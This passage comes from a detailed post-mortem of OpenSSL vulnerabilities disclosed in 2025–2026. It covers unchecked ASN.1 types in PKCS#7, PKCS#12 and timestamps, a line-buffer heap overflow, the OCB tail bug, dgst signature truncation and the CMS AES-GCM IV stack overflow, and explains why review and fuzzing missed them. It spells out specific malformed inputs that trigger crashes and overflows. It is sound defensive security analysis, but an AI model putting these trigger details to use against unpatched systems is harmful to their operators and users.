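3. `PKCS7_signatureVerify` hashes the content, then calls `PKCS7_digest_from_attributes` to get the hash from the message.
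4. `PKCS7_digest_from_attributes` finds the attribute and returns 255 as the address of an OCTET STRING.
5. `PKCS7_signatureVerify` tries to read the string's length at address 255. Modern operating systems normally leave that part of memory inaccessible, so the program crashes.

OpenSSL would have checked the signature only after step 5, so the attacker doesn't need a valid signature. The certificate must pass step 2, but certificates are public, so the attacker can include someone else's.

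The faulty function amounts to four lines:

```c
attr = get_attribute(attributes, messageDigest);
if (attr == NULL)
    return NULL;
return attr->value.octet_string;
```

Beck (2026), in *Ensure ASN1 types are checked before use*, inserted a check before the last line:

```c
if (attr->type != V_ASN1_OCTET_STRING)
    return NULL;
```

When the function returns NULL, `PKCS7_signatureVerify` reports that it can't find the hash and rejects the message. The boolean "false" would not have caused a crash here either, because OpenSSL stores it as 0, which looks the same as NULL.

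Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-22796* (2026) gives the bug a CVSS score of 5.3 (Medium). OpenSSL rated it Low on the grounds that it only causes a crash and that applications should be using the newer CMS functions.

The file still carries Young's copyright notice for 1995 to 1998, but the commit history proves only that the bug was there by May 1999. HackingPassion's *AI Finds 12 OpenSSL Vulnerabilities Including a 27-Year-Old Bug* states as fact that the bug was already in SSLeay, but it cites Fort's post, so it isn't independent confirmation of his claim.

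### Why tests and reviewers missed it

Tests of the decoder can't find this bug, because the decoder works correctly. To find it, a fuzz target would have to decode a message and then verify it. OpenSSL had no dedicated target for PKCS#7, and its CMS target stops after decoding.

Even with a suitable target, a fuzzer might have needed a long time to find this bug. If it changes only the tag, from 04 to 01, it produces a 32-byte boolean, which is invalid. It has to change several bytes together to keep the lengths consistent, while leaving enough of the message intact to reach the hash comparison. A developer could supply a message with a boolean in the right place, but would first have to suspect this kind of bug.

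Normal use wouldn't reveal the bug either, because signing software puts an OCTET STRING there. Test messages usually come from such software, and developers rarely write tests for wrong types. When BoringSSL's developers added a set of type checks in 2022, they wrote a test for only one of them because the others were harder to test.

A human reviewer had a better chance, but the function looks carefully written. It handles a missing attribute, and its declared return type is an OCTET STRING. The decoder checks the type of most fields before other code uses them, so a reviewer could easily assume it had done so here. They would have to know that attribute values are an exception to see the fault.

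Another function in OpenSSL's version of the file, `PKCS7_get_octet_string`, does check the tag. But a reviewer would have to compare the two functions to notice the difference, and they are about a thousand lines apart in LibreSSL's version.

### The same mistake in timestamps and PKCS#12 files

CVE-2025-69420 is in OpenSSL's timestamp-checking code. A timestamp is a signed statement from a server that a document existed at a certain time. OpenSSL reads it as a PKCS#7 message in which one signed attribute identifies the server's certificate. That attribute should be a SEQUENCE, ASN.1's type for a group of values, but OpenSSL treated it as a SEQUENCE without checking its tag.

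AISLE reported the fault in `ossl_ess_get_signing_cert`. Beck (2026) pointed out in *Verify ASN1 object's types before attempting to access them* that `ossl_ess_get_signing_cert_v2`, which reads a newer version of the attribute, had the same fault. He added the same condition to both functions.

Zoltan Glozik wrote the timestamp code for OpenSSL in 2002, according to the file that FreeBSD distributes, so this bug didn't come from SSLeay. A later developer made the same mistake that was in the code OpenSSL inherited from Young.

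In the timestamp functions, the crash happens when OpenSSL looks up where the attribute's bytes are, just before it passes them to a decoder. The decoder does check the bytes, so a reviewer might have found these functions especially safe-looking. Fuzzing could have found the crash with a target that verified timestamps, but there was none. Few people use the protocol, which also makes an accidental discovery less likely.

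CVE-2026-22795 is in `parse_bag`, a function that reads PKCS#12 files. These files keep each key or certificate in a "bag" that can have attributes. One attribute is a "friendly name", which should be a BMPString, a text format that uses two bytes per character. Another is an OCTET STRING that links a private key to its certificate. `parse_bag` read both without checking their tags.

Another function, `PKCS12_get_friendlyname`, reads the same name and checks its tag, as OpenBSD's *p12_attr.c* shows. Whoever wrote that check knew a file could contain the wrong type, but `parse_bag` apparently never got the same check.

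As with the PKCS#7 bug, the attacker can put a boolean where OpenSSL expects a string. A boolean has one byte of contents, so the resulting address is between 0 and 255, and the only effect is a crash, according to OpenSSL's advisory. The fuzz target added for PKCS#12 in 2026 calls the function that extracts keys and certificates, the right place to look for this bug, but it would still need to get past the file's integrity check.

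The age of the PKCS#12 bug is unclear. OpenSSL's advisory lists 1.1.1 as affected and 1.0.2 as unaffected. But OpenBSD's *p12_kiss.c* (2014), LibreSSL's copy of the file from July of that year, already contains both unchecked reads. LibreSSL had split from OpenSSL three months earlier, long before 1.1.1 existed. Unless something else in 1.0.2 prevented the crash, the bug is older than the advisory indicates.

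### A missing NULL check in PKCS#12 decryption

CVE-2025-69421 comes from a missing NULL check rather than a missing type check. A PKCS#12 file stores its encrypted parts inside PKCS#7 structures. `PKCS12_unpack_p7encdata` takes the encrypted bytes out of such a structure and passes them to `PKCS12_item_decrypt_d2i_ex` for decryption. If those bytes are missing from a malformed file, the decryption function receives a NULL pointer and crashes when it tries to read from it. The fix added five lines to the source file, according to FreeBSD's summary of the changes.

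A reviewer could read either function alone and find nothing clearly wrong, because a decryption function can reasonably expect some data, and its caller can reasonably leave error handling to the decryption code. The bug becomes visible only when someone follows a missing field from one function to the next.

A fuzzer does this automatically, so the lack of a PKCS#12 target is the best explanation for why fuzzing missed this bug.

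It is harder to explain why people missed the fault, because at least one developer looked for this kind of fault in the same code. In January 2024, Bahaa Naamneh reported crashes in LibreSSL's PKCS#12 code. According to LibreSSL's history of *pk7_doit.c*, a PKCS#7 structure has to state what type of content it holds, but the content is optional. Several functions had been written as if the content were always there.

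A LibreSSL developer with the username tb fixed these crashes on 25 January 2024. According to OpenBSD's log, the fix was one of ten changes that tb made to the PKCS#12 code that day, including repairs to memory leaks and a double-free. LibreSSL's decryption function lacked the same check as OpenSSL's, but OpenBSD's later log shows that tb added it only on 27 January 2026, after AISLE had reported the bug to OpenSSL.

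Lack of attention can't be the whole explanation, because an experienced developer who was working on PKCS#12 and had just seen several missing NULL checks still left one behind.

### Earlier fixes in OpenSSL

OpenSSL's developers had long known about unchecked ASN1_TYPE values. *Don't try to parse non string types*, an early, undated change by Henson, added a type check to a command-line tool. The tool had been reading any value as a string, a practice described in a code comment as "a little evil". The check rejected two non-string types, but not booleans.

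CVE-2015-0286, a vulnerability from March 2015, was in a function that compares two ASN1_TYPE values. The function had separate code for some types but none for booleans, so it treated them as strings and crashed. This was more serious than a crash in old message code because it could happen while OpenSSL was checking a certificate. An attacker could use it against a client, or against a server that asked clients for certificates. Henson's *Fix ASN1_TYPE_cmp* added three lines to compare booleans correctly.

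The same release fixed NULL pointer dereferences in PKCS#7 (CVE-2015-0289). LibreSSL copied these fixes the day OpenSSL published them, adding 83 lines and removing 15 in `pk7_doit.c`, the file with the oldest January bug. In June, OpenSSL (2015) released more security fixes, one of which changed the file again. FreeBSD's notice about that release describes another NULL pointer dereference in PKCS#7, caused by a message with missing content.

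Within four months, OpenSSL's developers twice released fixes for crashes caused by malformed PKCS#7 messages, and also fixed a bug in which OpenSSL treated a boolean as a string. They didn't fix `PKCS7_digest_from_attributes`, which had both problems.

A related bug that came to light in February 2023 involved the opposite mistake. According to OpenSSL's change log, as reproduced by FreeBSD, OpenSSL stored one kind of address in a certificate as a plain string but later read it as an ASN1_TYPE.

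### A fix in LibreSSL ten years earlier

A LibreSSL developer with the username miod found the oldest of the twelve bugs and fixed it on 19 July 2015, more than ten years before AISLE reported it. The fix added a missing check to `PKCS7_digest_from_attributes`, the same two-line check that OpenSSL added in 2026.

Earlier that week miod had fixed two other problems in the file and credited Coverity, a commercial static analyser, with finding both. The entry for the type check doesn't mention Coverity, but miod may have noticed the fault while working through the tool's warnings.

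AISLE's post on the release calls the twelve vulnerabilities "previously unknown". As far as anyone can tell, OpenSSL's maintainers didn't know about them, but a fork had already fixed this one. OpenSSL kept the bug for another decade because nobody carried the fix over. The bug's long survival is therefore weaker evidence that people couldn't find it than its age suggests.

The LibreSSL change would have been easy to overlook. Its developers described it in the log only as verifying the types of ASN.1 objects before using them. They didn't mention a crash, a vulnerability or PKCS#7, and they were making many other changes to the same code. Someone at OpenSSL would have had to read those changes regularly and recognize that this one mattered.

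Nor did miod find every case. LibreSSL's copy of `parse_bag` still had both unchecked reads when OpenSSL announced its fixes in January 2026.

### How the January fixes spread from one report

Bob Beck, who had worked on LibreSSL since 2014 and was working on OpenSSL by 2026, connected the old fix with the new reports. AISLE's Luigino Camastra reported the timestamp bug on 16 December 2025, and Beck fixed it in a patch with almost the same title as miod's 2015 change. In the second patch, Beck wrote that LibreSSL had already fixed some of the faults and that a scan of OpenSSL's code for the same pattern had found others.

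Together, the two patches added checks in six places:

| Value | File | Expected type | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of a signed message | `pk7_doit.c` | OCTET STRING | CVE-2026-22796 |
| Friendly name in a PKCS#12 file | `p12_kiss.c` | BMPString | CVE-2026-22795 |
| Key identifier in a PKCS#12 file | `p12_kiss.c` | OCTET STRING | CVE-2026-22795 |
| Certificate identifier in a timestamp | `ts_rsp_verify.c` | SEQUENCE | CVE-2025-69420 |
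| Newer version of that identifier | `ts_rsp_verify.c` | SEQUENCE | CVE-2025-69420 |
| Data built by a command-line tool | `s_client.c` | SEQUENCE | None |

It is unclear who first noticed the PKCS#7 and PKCS#12 bugs in OpenSSL. OpenSSL credits Camastra, and Mráz gives 8 January 2026 as the date of both reports, but Beck's patches are dated 7 January. If these dates are right, Beck had fixed the bugs the day before AISLE reported them.

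The dates don't prove this. Both patches have the same timestamp to the second, so they probably began as a single change. Git, the system OpenSSL uses to track its code, normally keeps the original date when a developer edits a patch, so Beck could have written the timestamp fix on 7 January and added the rest after Camastra's reports.

The second patch mentions neither AISLE nor a CVE, and it went through OpenSSL's public system for proposed changes. The maintainers may at first have seen it as routine hardening. That could also explain why the first version of the January advisory left out these two bugs.

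If Beck did find them first, two of the twelve discoveries would owe a lot to a maintainer's memory and follow-up, though AISLE's report prompted his search. AISLE's coverage of the pattern was incomplete at first because its December report named only one of the two nearly identical timestamp functions.

### Why one fix did not lead to the others

Beck doesn't say how he did the scan, but the basic method doesn't require AI. To read a value from an ASN1_TYPE, code normally has to name a member of the union, such as `value.octet_string`. A text search for those names finds the places to review, and someone then has to check whether the code in each place tests the tag first. OpenSSL's developers could have done this after the boolean bug of March 2015, and probably would have found the PKCS#7 fault if they had.

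One likely reason they didn't is that people tend to fix only the reported fault. A report names a function and describes how to crash it, so the work seems done once the crash stops. Small fixes are also easier to review and to apply to several release branches.

The same thing happened with a different kind of bug in 2022. OpenSSL fixed a flaw in `c_rehash`, a script for managing certificate files, that could let an attacker run commands, then had to fix more such flaws in the same script the next month. According to the change log that FreeBSD reproduces, developers hadn't found the others when they fixed the first. Since they missed related flaws within a single script, it is less surprising that they missed some in other directories.

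The faults also look different because the hash, friendly name and certificate identifier use three different members of the union, and the functions that read them belong to different formats. A developer who knows about CVE-2015-0286 has an obvious reason to look at timestamps only if they think of it as a failure to check a tag rather than a bug in comparing values.

BoringSSL's developers looked for missing type checks in 2022, but they described the checks they added as "Not comprehensive" and said they had covered the obvious cases. A safer design would make callers state the type they want whenever they read a value, so that a wrong type always produced an error. Another approach is to avoid the ASN1_TYPE structure, which has basically one use left in BoringSSL, according to that library's *Test ASN1_TYPE parsing more extensively*.

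Beck's scan looked for unchecked types, so it wouldn't necessarily find a missing optional field. Researchers reported more missing checks in OpenSSL later in 2026, including CVE-2026-63076 and CVE-2026-28389. The latter is a crash in CMS decryption that, according to AISLE, three other groups reported at about the same time.

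## Faults that malformed input files would not reveal

Someone can find a missing type or NULL check by opening enough malformed files and waiting for a crash. That approach would not have found three other bugs from January:

- CVE-2025-68160, in the line-buffering filter, is a buffer overflow that depends on how another part of the program behaves.
- CVE-2025-69418, in OCB encryption, leaves the end of an ordinary message unencrypted.
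- CVE-2025-15469, in the `openssl dgst` command, produces a signature that covers only the first 16 MB of a file.

OpenSSL rated all three Low severity.

### A long line and a partial write

OpenSSL programs read and write data through objects called BIOs, which a developer can join into a chain. The last BIO in the chain reads from or writes to a file, a network connection or an area of memory. The others are filters, which change or hold the data before passing it on. For example, a program on VMS might write its messages to the line-buffering filter, which would pass them line by line to a BIO for the log file.

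A BIO may accept only part of the data it is given. If a program tries to write 30,000 bytes, the BIO may take 4,000 and return that number. This is called a short write. It isn't an error, and it can easily happen when a network connection has room for only some of the data. The program then has to keep the rest and try again. OpenSSL's *BIO_F_BUFFER(3)*, the manual page for a related filter, warns that emptying the buffer may take more than one attempt if the end of the chain doesn't wait for space.

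The line-buffering filter has a 10,240-byte buffer for text that has no line break yet. In OpenSSL's code before the fix, the filter handled such text as follows when the buffer was empty:

1. If the text was longer than the buffer, the filter tried once to write all of it to the next BIO.
2. It subtracted the number of bytes that the next BIO had accepted.
3. It copied whatever was left into the buffer, without checking that it fitted.

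Step 3 can overflow the buffer when the next BIO accepts only part of a long text. If the program writes 30,000 bytes and the next BIO accepts only 4,000, the filter copies the remaining 26,000 into a 10,240-byte buffer and overwrites the 15,760 bytes that follow it on the heap. The two most obvious cases are safe. A short text skips the write and fits in the buffer, and a long text that the next BIO accepts in full leaves nothing to copy.

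An overflow requires the next BIO to accept some of the text but leave more than 10,240 bytes. If it accepts nothing, the function returns before the copy, and if it leaves 10,240 bytes or fewer, they fit. The shortest text that can cause an overflow is therefore 10,242 bytes long, and the next BIO must accept exactly one of those bytes.

No input file can contain a partial write. A fuzz target that sent text through the filter and collected the output in memory would never trigger the bug, because OpenSSL's memory BIO normally accepts everything. The developer would have to replace it with a BIO that accepts only part of each write. The text would also need a long stretch without a line break, and 10,242 random bytes would contain about 40 line breaks. A seed with a long enough stretch would solve that problem, and AddressSanitizer would then report the overflow.

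It is less obvious why human readers missed the bug, because the same function handles short writes correctly elsewhere. When it sends text that is already in the buffer, it moves whatever the next BIO didn't accept to the front and tries again. A reviewer who saw that code first might well have assumed that the rest of the function handled short writes correctly too.

An uncorrected typo suggests that few people read the end of the function closely. The comment directly above the unsafe copy describes "text that doesn't and with a NL", where "and" should be "end" and NL means a line break. The typo was already in the version from 2000, which carries Young's copyright notice, and it was still there when AISLE reported the bug. This is only a hint, because people do skip over typos.

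The version from 2000 had a second memory error. When it searched the text for a line break and found none, it read one byte past the end. The later version doesn't, so at some point a developer fixed this small error but left a worse one about 70 lines further down in the same function.

Ordinary use was unlikely to reveal the bug either, because few people outside VMS had reason to run the filter. According to Mráz, TLS connections don't use it by default. An attacker would need an application that passed long text they could influence through the filter to a BIO that made short writes at the right moment. Mráz thought it unlikely that an attacker could control those circumstances.

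*Fix heap buffer overflow in BIO_f_linebuffer* (Horman, 2026) replaced the single copy with a loop that copies only as much as fits. When the buffer is full, the filter writes its contents to the next BIO, then continues copying. The fix also corrected the comment.

### The last bytes of an OCB message

Krovetz and Rogaway's *The OCB Authenticated-Encryption Algorithm* defines OCB for ciphers, such as AES, that work on 128-bit (16-byte) blocks. To let the recipient detect changes, the sender calculates a tag, a short value that depends on the key and the whole message. The recipient recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

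For each full block P, OCB uses a different offset Δ and calculates

C = Δ ⊕ E(P ⊕ Δ)

where E is encryption with the key and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit (exclusive or). It also combines all the blocks of the original message into a checksum, from which it later makes the tag.

A message often ends with a tail shorter than 16 bytes. OCB encrypts one more offset to get a 16-byte pad, XORs the tail with the same number of pad bytes, and adds the tail to the checksum.

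OpenSSL's *ocb128.c* has a fast and a slow way to encrypt the full blocks. In simplified form, the code before the fix was:

```c
if (stream != NULL) {
    stream(in, out, num_blocks);      /* all full blocks at once */
} else {
    for (i = 0; i < num_blocks; i++) {
        encrypt_block(in, out);       /* one block at a time */
        in += 16;
        out += 16;
    }
}
if (last_len > 0)
    encrypt_tail(in, out, last_len);
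```

The pointers `in` and `out` mark the current position in the original message and in the output. The slow loop moves both forward by 16 bytes after each block, so they point to the tail when the loop finishes. The fast routine, `stream`, receives only copies of the pointers, so the originals stay at the beginning.

A 40-byte message has two full blocks and a tail of 8 bytes. With the fast routine, this happens:

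1. `stream` encrypts bytes 1 to 32 correctly.
2. `in` and `out` still point to byte 1, although they should now point to byte 33.
3. The tail code processes 8 bytes from the beginning of the message and writes the result over the first 8 bytes of finished output.
4. It adds those 8 bytes to the checksum in place of the real tail.
5. The function returns and reports success, having never touched bytes 33 to 40.

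If the program encrypts the message in place, with one buffer for input and output, the last 8 bytes stay unencrypted, and anyone who intercepts the message can read them. If the program uses a separate output buffer, the last 8 bytes are whatever that buffer already contained.

The tag doesn't depend on the last 8 bytes, so Mráz warned that an attacker could change them without detection. But such a message is hard to use, because step 3 has damaged the first block of ciphertext, which then decrypts to nonsense. This makes the recipient's checksum wrong, so the tag check will fail even if nobody has altered the message, whether or not the recipient's software has the same bug.

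A program that called the function this way would therefore have failed on its first message of an unsuitable length, giving the developer good reason to investigate. No earlier report is known, which suggests that few programs, if any, used the function like this and that the bug is less dangerous than "unencrypted and unauthenticated" sounds.

Only builds with hardware acceleration have the fault. `stream` is a routine that uses processor instructions for AES, such as Intel's AES-NI. Without this routine, the function uses the slow loop, which is correct. Even with acceleration, two kinds of message don't trigger the fault: those shorter than 16 bytes, which have no full block and so avoid the fast routine, and those whose length is a multiple of 16, which have no tail.

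Most applications encrypt through the general EVP interface, which hid the fault by separating full blocks from a partial block, the combination that causes the problem. When an application passes 40 bytes to EVP, EVP sends the first 32 to the low-level function in one call and the last 8 in another, and gives the second call the correct starting position. An application that passed all 40 bytes directly to the low-level function at once was still using it properly, because a comment in `ocb128.c` allows a partial block in the final call and doesn't forbid full blocks before it.

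The fault is about eight and a half years old or slightly older. The file's line-by-line history shows that Andy Polyakov added the fast routine on 2 December 2015. On 25 May 2017 he added the lines in the slow loop that move the pointers, and the tail code that relies on them. The 2015 version may have found the tail in some other way. If so, Polyakov created the bug in 2017, when he tidied the slow loop and forgot that the fast routine needed the same change.

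A human reader could have found the bug by comparing the two branches, which are next to each other in one function. The decryption function repeats the code and the mistake, which gave readers a second chance to find it.

The fix adds the missing code that moves both pointers forward by 16 bytes per block after each call to `stream`. OpenSSL developer Pocs (2026) wrote the patch, *Fix OCB AES-NI/HW stream path unauthenticated/unencrypted trailing bytes*, although the advisory credits Fort with developing the fix.

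### A signature on the first 16 MB

The `openssl dgst` command can sign a file and check a signature. With many signature algorithms, it reads the file in pieces, hashes them as it goes and signs the final hash, so the file can be any size. But OpenSSL offers some algorithms only in "one-shot" form, in which the signing function needs the whole message at once. These include Ed25519, Ed448 and the newer ML-DSA, which is meant to resist quantum computers.

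For these algorithms, `dgst` first loads the file into memory, up to a limit of 16 MB (16,777,216 bytes). It used a helper function, `bio_to_mem`, that read 1,024 bytes at a time until it reached the end of the file or the limit. The function then returned the number of bytes it had read, which was the same for a 200 MB file as for one of exactly 16 MB. `dgst` checked only that this number was above zero, so it signed only the first 16 MB of the larger file and reported success.

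Suppose a software company signs a 200 MB installer with Ed25519 using this command, and a customer checks the signature with the same command. Both times, the command reads only the first 16 MB. Someone who controls the download server could replace the other 184 MB, and the signature would still pass the customer's check.

Signing and checking with `dgst` give matching results because both make the same mistake. If the customer used software that read the whole file, it would reject the company's signature even for an unaltered installer. `dgst` would also reject a correct signature that another program had made for the same file. Such failures could have exposed the bug, but only if someone tried a file above 16 MB with two different tools. Even then, that person might have blamed the other tool or a damaged download.

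The bug exists only in versions 3.5 and 3.6, so it was less than a year old when AISLE reported it. Auditors had little time to find it, so its survival is weak evidence about human review. The bug affected Ed25519 as much as post-quantum signatures, although AISLE's post describes it as a post-quantum signature bug.

*Report truncation in oneshot `openssl dgst -sign`* (Dukhovni, 2026) changed the helper to return success or failure separately from the number of bytes. The command now stops with an error if the file exceeds the limit, which is still 16 MB. For users who can't update, Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15469* recommends keeping files below that size, choosing an algorithm that processes files in pieces, or signing and verifying through the library.

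### Tests that could have caught the faults

Developers can find bugs like these with several established methods that don't involve AI. The simplest is a round-trip test, which encrypts a message, decrypts it and checks that the result matches the original. A known-answer test runs a function on a fixed input and compares the output with an answer from a trusted source. Differential testing gives two implementations the same input, and if their outputs differ, at least one is wrong. Developers can also replace part of the program with a substitute designed to misbehave, such as a BIO that accepts only one byte at a time.

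The table shows which of these tests would reveal each fault under the right conditions.

| Test | Line-buffering filter | OCB | `openssl dgst` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip with the same code | No | Yes, at 40 bytes | No, because both steps ignore the same bytes |
| Known answer | No, unless the next BIO makes short writes | Yes, at 40 bytes | Yes, for a file above 16 MB |
| Two implementations | No, unless the next BIO makes short writes | Yes, comparing the fast and slow paths | Yes, comparing the command with the library |
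| Simulated short writes | Yes, with a text of at least 10,242 bytes | No | No |

*The OCB tests must call the low-level function directly and use the fast routine.*

OpenSSL already had known-answer tests for OCB at suitable lengths. Henson's *Add OCB support and test vectors for evp_test* added 18 cases with messages of 0, 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 bytes. Six of them used 24 or 40 bytes, which include a full block and a tail. According to a comment in the test file, the answers for two of the six came from a reference implementation. Any of the six would have failed if it had called the low-level function with the fast routine.

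But Henson's tests used EVP, which splits the message before it reaches the faulty code. This was sensible, because most applications use EVP, but it left a public function without its own test. Like Mozilla's fuzzing of NSS, the tests ran the faulty code, but never in a way that would make it fail.

Differential testing would have suited OCB especially well because both implementations were already in the same function. A developer could encrypt a message with the fast routine, encrypt it again with `stream` set to NULL, and compare the ciphertexts and tags. If they did this for every length from 1 to 64 bytes, 45 of the 64 comparisons would trigger the bug. They wouldn't need a known correct ciphertext for each length or a reason to suspect the tail. A fuzzer could run the same comparison on longer messages and on messages split across several calls.

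A developer could also have found the `dgst` fault without suspecting it. Mráz noted that the command's behaviour contradicted its documentation, which called for an error when a file was too long. A test that checked for this error with a file of 16 MB plus one byte would have failed immediately.

Testing the line-buffering filter took more imagination because the developer had to think of short writes, long text and a missing line break together. A substitute BIO that accepts a random number of bytes would help find such combinations, and it could also test every other filter in OpenSSL.

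OpenSSL's regular tests can't have included the right checks for OCB and `dgst`, since those checks would have failed every time. The evidence that they lacked the right check for the filter is a little weaker, because that test would also have needed to detect the damage.

None of the three patches adds a test. The patches by Horman and Pocs each change only the faulty source file, and the one by Dukhovni changes four files, all in the command-line tools. OpenSSL's developers may have added tests separately. Without tests, a later change could bring the same faults back, or related faults could go unnoticed. Another OCB vulnerability, CVE-2026-45445, became public later in 2026.

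## Two overflows in code written after Heartbleed

The two most serious bugs of January 2026 are in features that OpenSSL added in 2020 and 2024, so neglected code from the 1990s can't explain why they survived. By 2020, the project required a review of every change, and OSS-Fuzz was testing the library continuously.

Both bugs are stack buffer overflows. In each case, OpenSSL took a length from an incoming message or file and wrote that many bytes into a fixed-size buffer without checking that they would fit. Heartbleed also came from an unchecked length, but it made OpenSSL read past the end of a buffer rather than write past it.

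| | CVE-2025-15467 (High) | CVE-2025-11187 (Moderate) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | CMS messages encrypted with AES-GCM | PBMAC1 integrity check for PKCS#12 files |
| Merged into OpenSSL | 8 September 2020 | 7 August 2024 |
| First version with the bug | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Size of the buffer | 16 bytes | 64 bytes |
| AISLE's report | 14 December 2025 | 11 September 2025 |
| Time from merge to report | 5 years and 3 months | 13 months |

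### An initialization vector of any length

Like OCB, AES-GCM encrypts a message with AES and produces a tag. It needs an initialization vector (IV), a starting value that makes identical messages look different once encrypted. The IV isn't secret, and the recipient needs the same one, so the sender includes it in the message.

The standard for AES-GCM in CMS stores the IV as an ordinary OCTET STRING. The definition, which Baudoin (2015) quoted to OpenSSL's developers in *The CMS encrypt command uses the wrong ASN.1 encoding*, recommends 12 bytes but does not require it. A 20-byte IV is therefore unusual, but nothing in the definition requires the decoder to reject it.

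OpenSSL reserves 16 bytes for an IV. During decryption, a function named `evp_cipher_get_asn1_aead_params` copies the IV out of the message. In simplified form, the code before the fix was:

```c
unsigned char iv[16];

len = read_iv(message, NULL, 16);   /* find the length */
if (len <= 0)
    return -1;
read_iv(message, iv, len);          /* copy the IV */
memcpy(params->iv, iv, len);        /* copy it again */
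```

Here `read_iv` stands for a helper function that takes a destination and a maximum length. AISLE's *OpenSSL Stack Overflow* traces the fault through both functions. With a 20-byte IV, this happens:

1. The first call has no destination, so it copies nothing and returns the full length, 20. The limit of 16 has no effect because the helper applies it only to copying.
2. The function checks only that the length is above zero.
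3. The second call passes 20 as the limit. The helper copies all 20 bytes into the 16-byte buffer and overwrites the 4 bytes after it.
4. The function copies the same 20 bytes into another 16-byte buffer, which also overflows.

The tag can't prevent this because OpenSSL can check the tag only after processing the encrypted message, and it needs the IV to start processing. An attacker therefore doesn't need a valid key, as Mráz noted in the advisory.

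*Correct handling of AEAD-encrypted CMS with inadmissibly long IV* (Ustinov, 2026) replaced the two calls with one that copies at most 16 bytes, and the function now rejects the message if the IV is longer. The change added two lines and removed three. Ustinov also added a test, unlike the developers who fixed the line-buffering filter, OCB and `dgst`. The test gives OpenSSL a message with a 17-byte IV and requires a clean error.

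### How the faulty change passed review

Nobody could have found this bug before 2020. The `openssl cms` command had once accepted AES-GCM but wrote the IV in the wrong format, as Baudoin had reported. Henson (2015) replied in *The CMS encrypt command uses the wrong ASN.1 encoding* that CMS didn't support GCM and that the command now returned an error.

Jakub Zelenka, an outside contributor, wrote proper support. In *CMS and GCM*, Zelenka (2019) told a user that the code just needed a review from OpenSSL's committers, and offered to update it "once anyone is interested in reviewing it". OpenSSL merged it 15 months later as commit `924663c3`. Shane Lontis of Oracle and Tomáš Mráz reviewed it, according to Zelenka's *[openssl] master update* (2020). OpenSSL listed the feature as an addition in version 3.0.

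The commit added 686 lines across 26 files, including tests and documentation. At the commonly recommended speed of 200 lines an hour, a careful reading would take about three and a half hours. The time the reviewers spent is unknown.

The faulty function is short but easy to misread. Its first call passes the maximum IV length to a helper, so the function seems to enforce a limit. To see that it doesn't, a reviewer has to look up the helper in another file and notice that it returns the full length even when it copies less. An older function with the same behaviour had a comment that began "we return the actual length", but Zelenka's commit deleted the comment while moving the shared code into a new function. Ustinov's fix added a fuller explanation above three functions.

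However, the reviewers had a correct example in front of them. OpenSSL's existing function for reading other ciphers' IVs, `EVP_CIPHER_get_asn1_iv`, checks that the cipher's IV length fits in the buffer, copies no more than that length, and rejects a message whose IV has a different length. Zelenka moved this function further up the file, so the published diff shows its old lines, including the length check, as deletions directly above the new lines that lack one. A reviewer could have compared them, but would first have had to separate two functions that the diff tool had mixed together.

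The reviewers also missed that one test has "AES-256-GCM" in its name but runs AES-128-GCM. The mistake is harmless, but it suggests that they didn't check every line closely.

Of the twelve January bugs, this one has some of the best evidence that people read the faulty code and missed the fault. Two developers reviewed the code before OpenSSL accepted it, one more than had reviewed the Heartbleed code. The Trail of Bits auditors then worked on neighbouring functions in 2023 and did not report the bug. It was still avoidable, because whoever wrote the older function had included the necessary check.

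### Messages the first advisory left out

Mráz's January advisory said that the bug affected AuthEnvelopedData, the type of CMS message that Zelenka had added for authenticated encryption. On 10 February 2026 Jan Lübbe, of the embedded Linux company Pengutronix, reported that it also affected ordinary EnvelopedData messages, an older type without a tag. Mráz corrected the advisory on 25 February and credited Lübbe in *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)* (2026).

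Both message types were vulnerable because, in Zelenka's code, they share a function that prepares the decryption, `cms_EncryptedContent_init_bio`. It looks up the cipher named in the message and, for AES-GCM, calls the function with the overflow. OpenSSL's standard encryption function chooses AuthEnvelopedData when it creates a message with AES-GCM. But the decryption code didn't reject an EnvelopedData message that named AES-GCM, so an attacker could send one.

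Anyone who had installed the January update was already safe, because Ustinov had fixed the code that both message types use. The correction mattered to people who hadn't updated. For example, an administrator who blocked AuthEnvelopedData messages as a temporary measure would have remained exposed for four weeks without knowing it.

After AISLE found the bug and the maintainers analysed and fixed it, the published description still covered only one of the two affected types. Lübbe's contribution shows the value of people looking again after a fix, although the advisory doesn't say how he found the problem or whether he used AI. NVD's *CVE-2026-34182* (2026) records another failure to check fields in AuthEnvelopedData messages.

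It is less clear whether PKCS#7 is affected. In his advisory, Mráz warns about applications that process "CMS or PKCS#7 content", whereas AISLE says that OpenSSL's older PKCS#7 decryption functions never reach the faulty code. Zelenka's commit supports AISLE's claim. He left the PKCS#7 code alone, and the new function returns immediately unless its caller provides somewhere to store the IV, which older callers don't do. Both statements may be correct, since an application can open many PKCS#7 messages with the newer CMS functions.

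### Why the 9.8 score differs from OpenSSL's rating

The CVSS score of 9.8 assumes that an attacker can reach the bug over a network, without an account or anyone's help, and take complete control. OpenCVE (2026), a site that tracks changes to vulnerability records, shows that this score appeared within hours of the release. On 19 March 2026, a score of 8.8 replaced it. The new score's only different assumption is that someone has to do something, such as open a message.

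For this bug, the CVSS formula comes to

score = 5.87 + 4.57 × *u*

rounded up to one decimal place. The first number represents the damage, which both versions rate as high as possible. The value of *u* is 0.85 if the attack needs no user action and 0.62 if it does.

| User action | Calculation | Score | CVSS category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Required | 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71 | 8.8 | High |

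Either assumption can be right, depending on the software. A mail gateway may decrypt incoming messages without any user action, but other programs decrypt a message only when its recipient opens it.

Neither score reflects how common the affected configuration is, whereas OpenSSL's ratings do. Most servers use OpenSSL for TLS, which doesn't involve CMS messages, so the maintainers' rating of High is reasonable even if you accept the original 9.8.

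An attacker can use the bug to crash a vulnerable program, but taking control of it is much harder on a modern system. Many OpenSSL builds place a secret value, called a stack canary, between the buffers and the return address. If an overflow changes this value, the program stops before it can jump to the attacker's code. Operating systems also place code and data at unpredictable addresses. AISLE thinks an attacker would probably need another vulnerability that reveals the canary or those addresses.

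Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15467* also states that stack protections reduce the risk of an attacker running code, although a crash remains possible. Manufacturers don't all build OpenSSL the same way, so this may not hold for every device. NVD's *CVE-2025-15467* lists many Siemens products, including industrial routers. A product can be listed because it contains a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, even if it never decrypts CMS messages.

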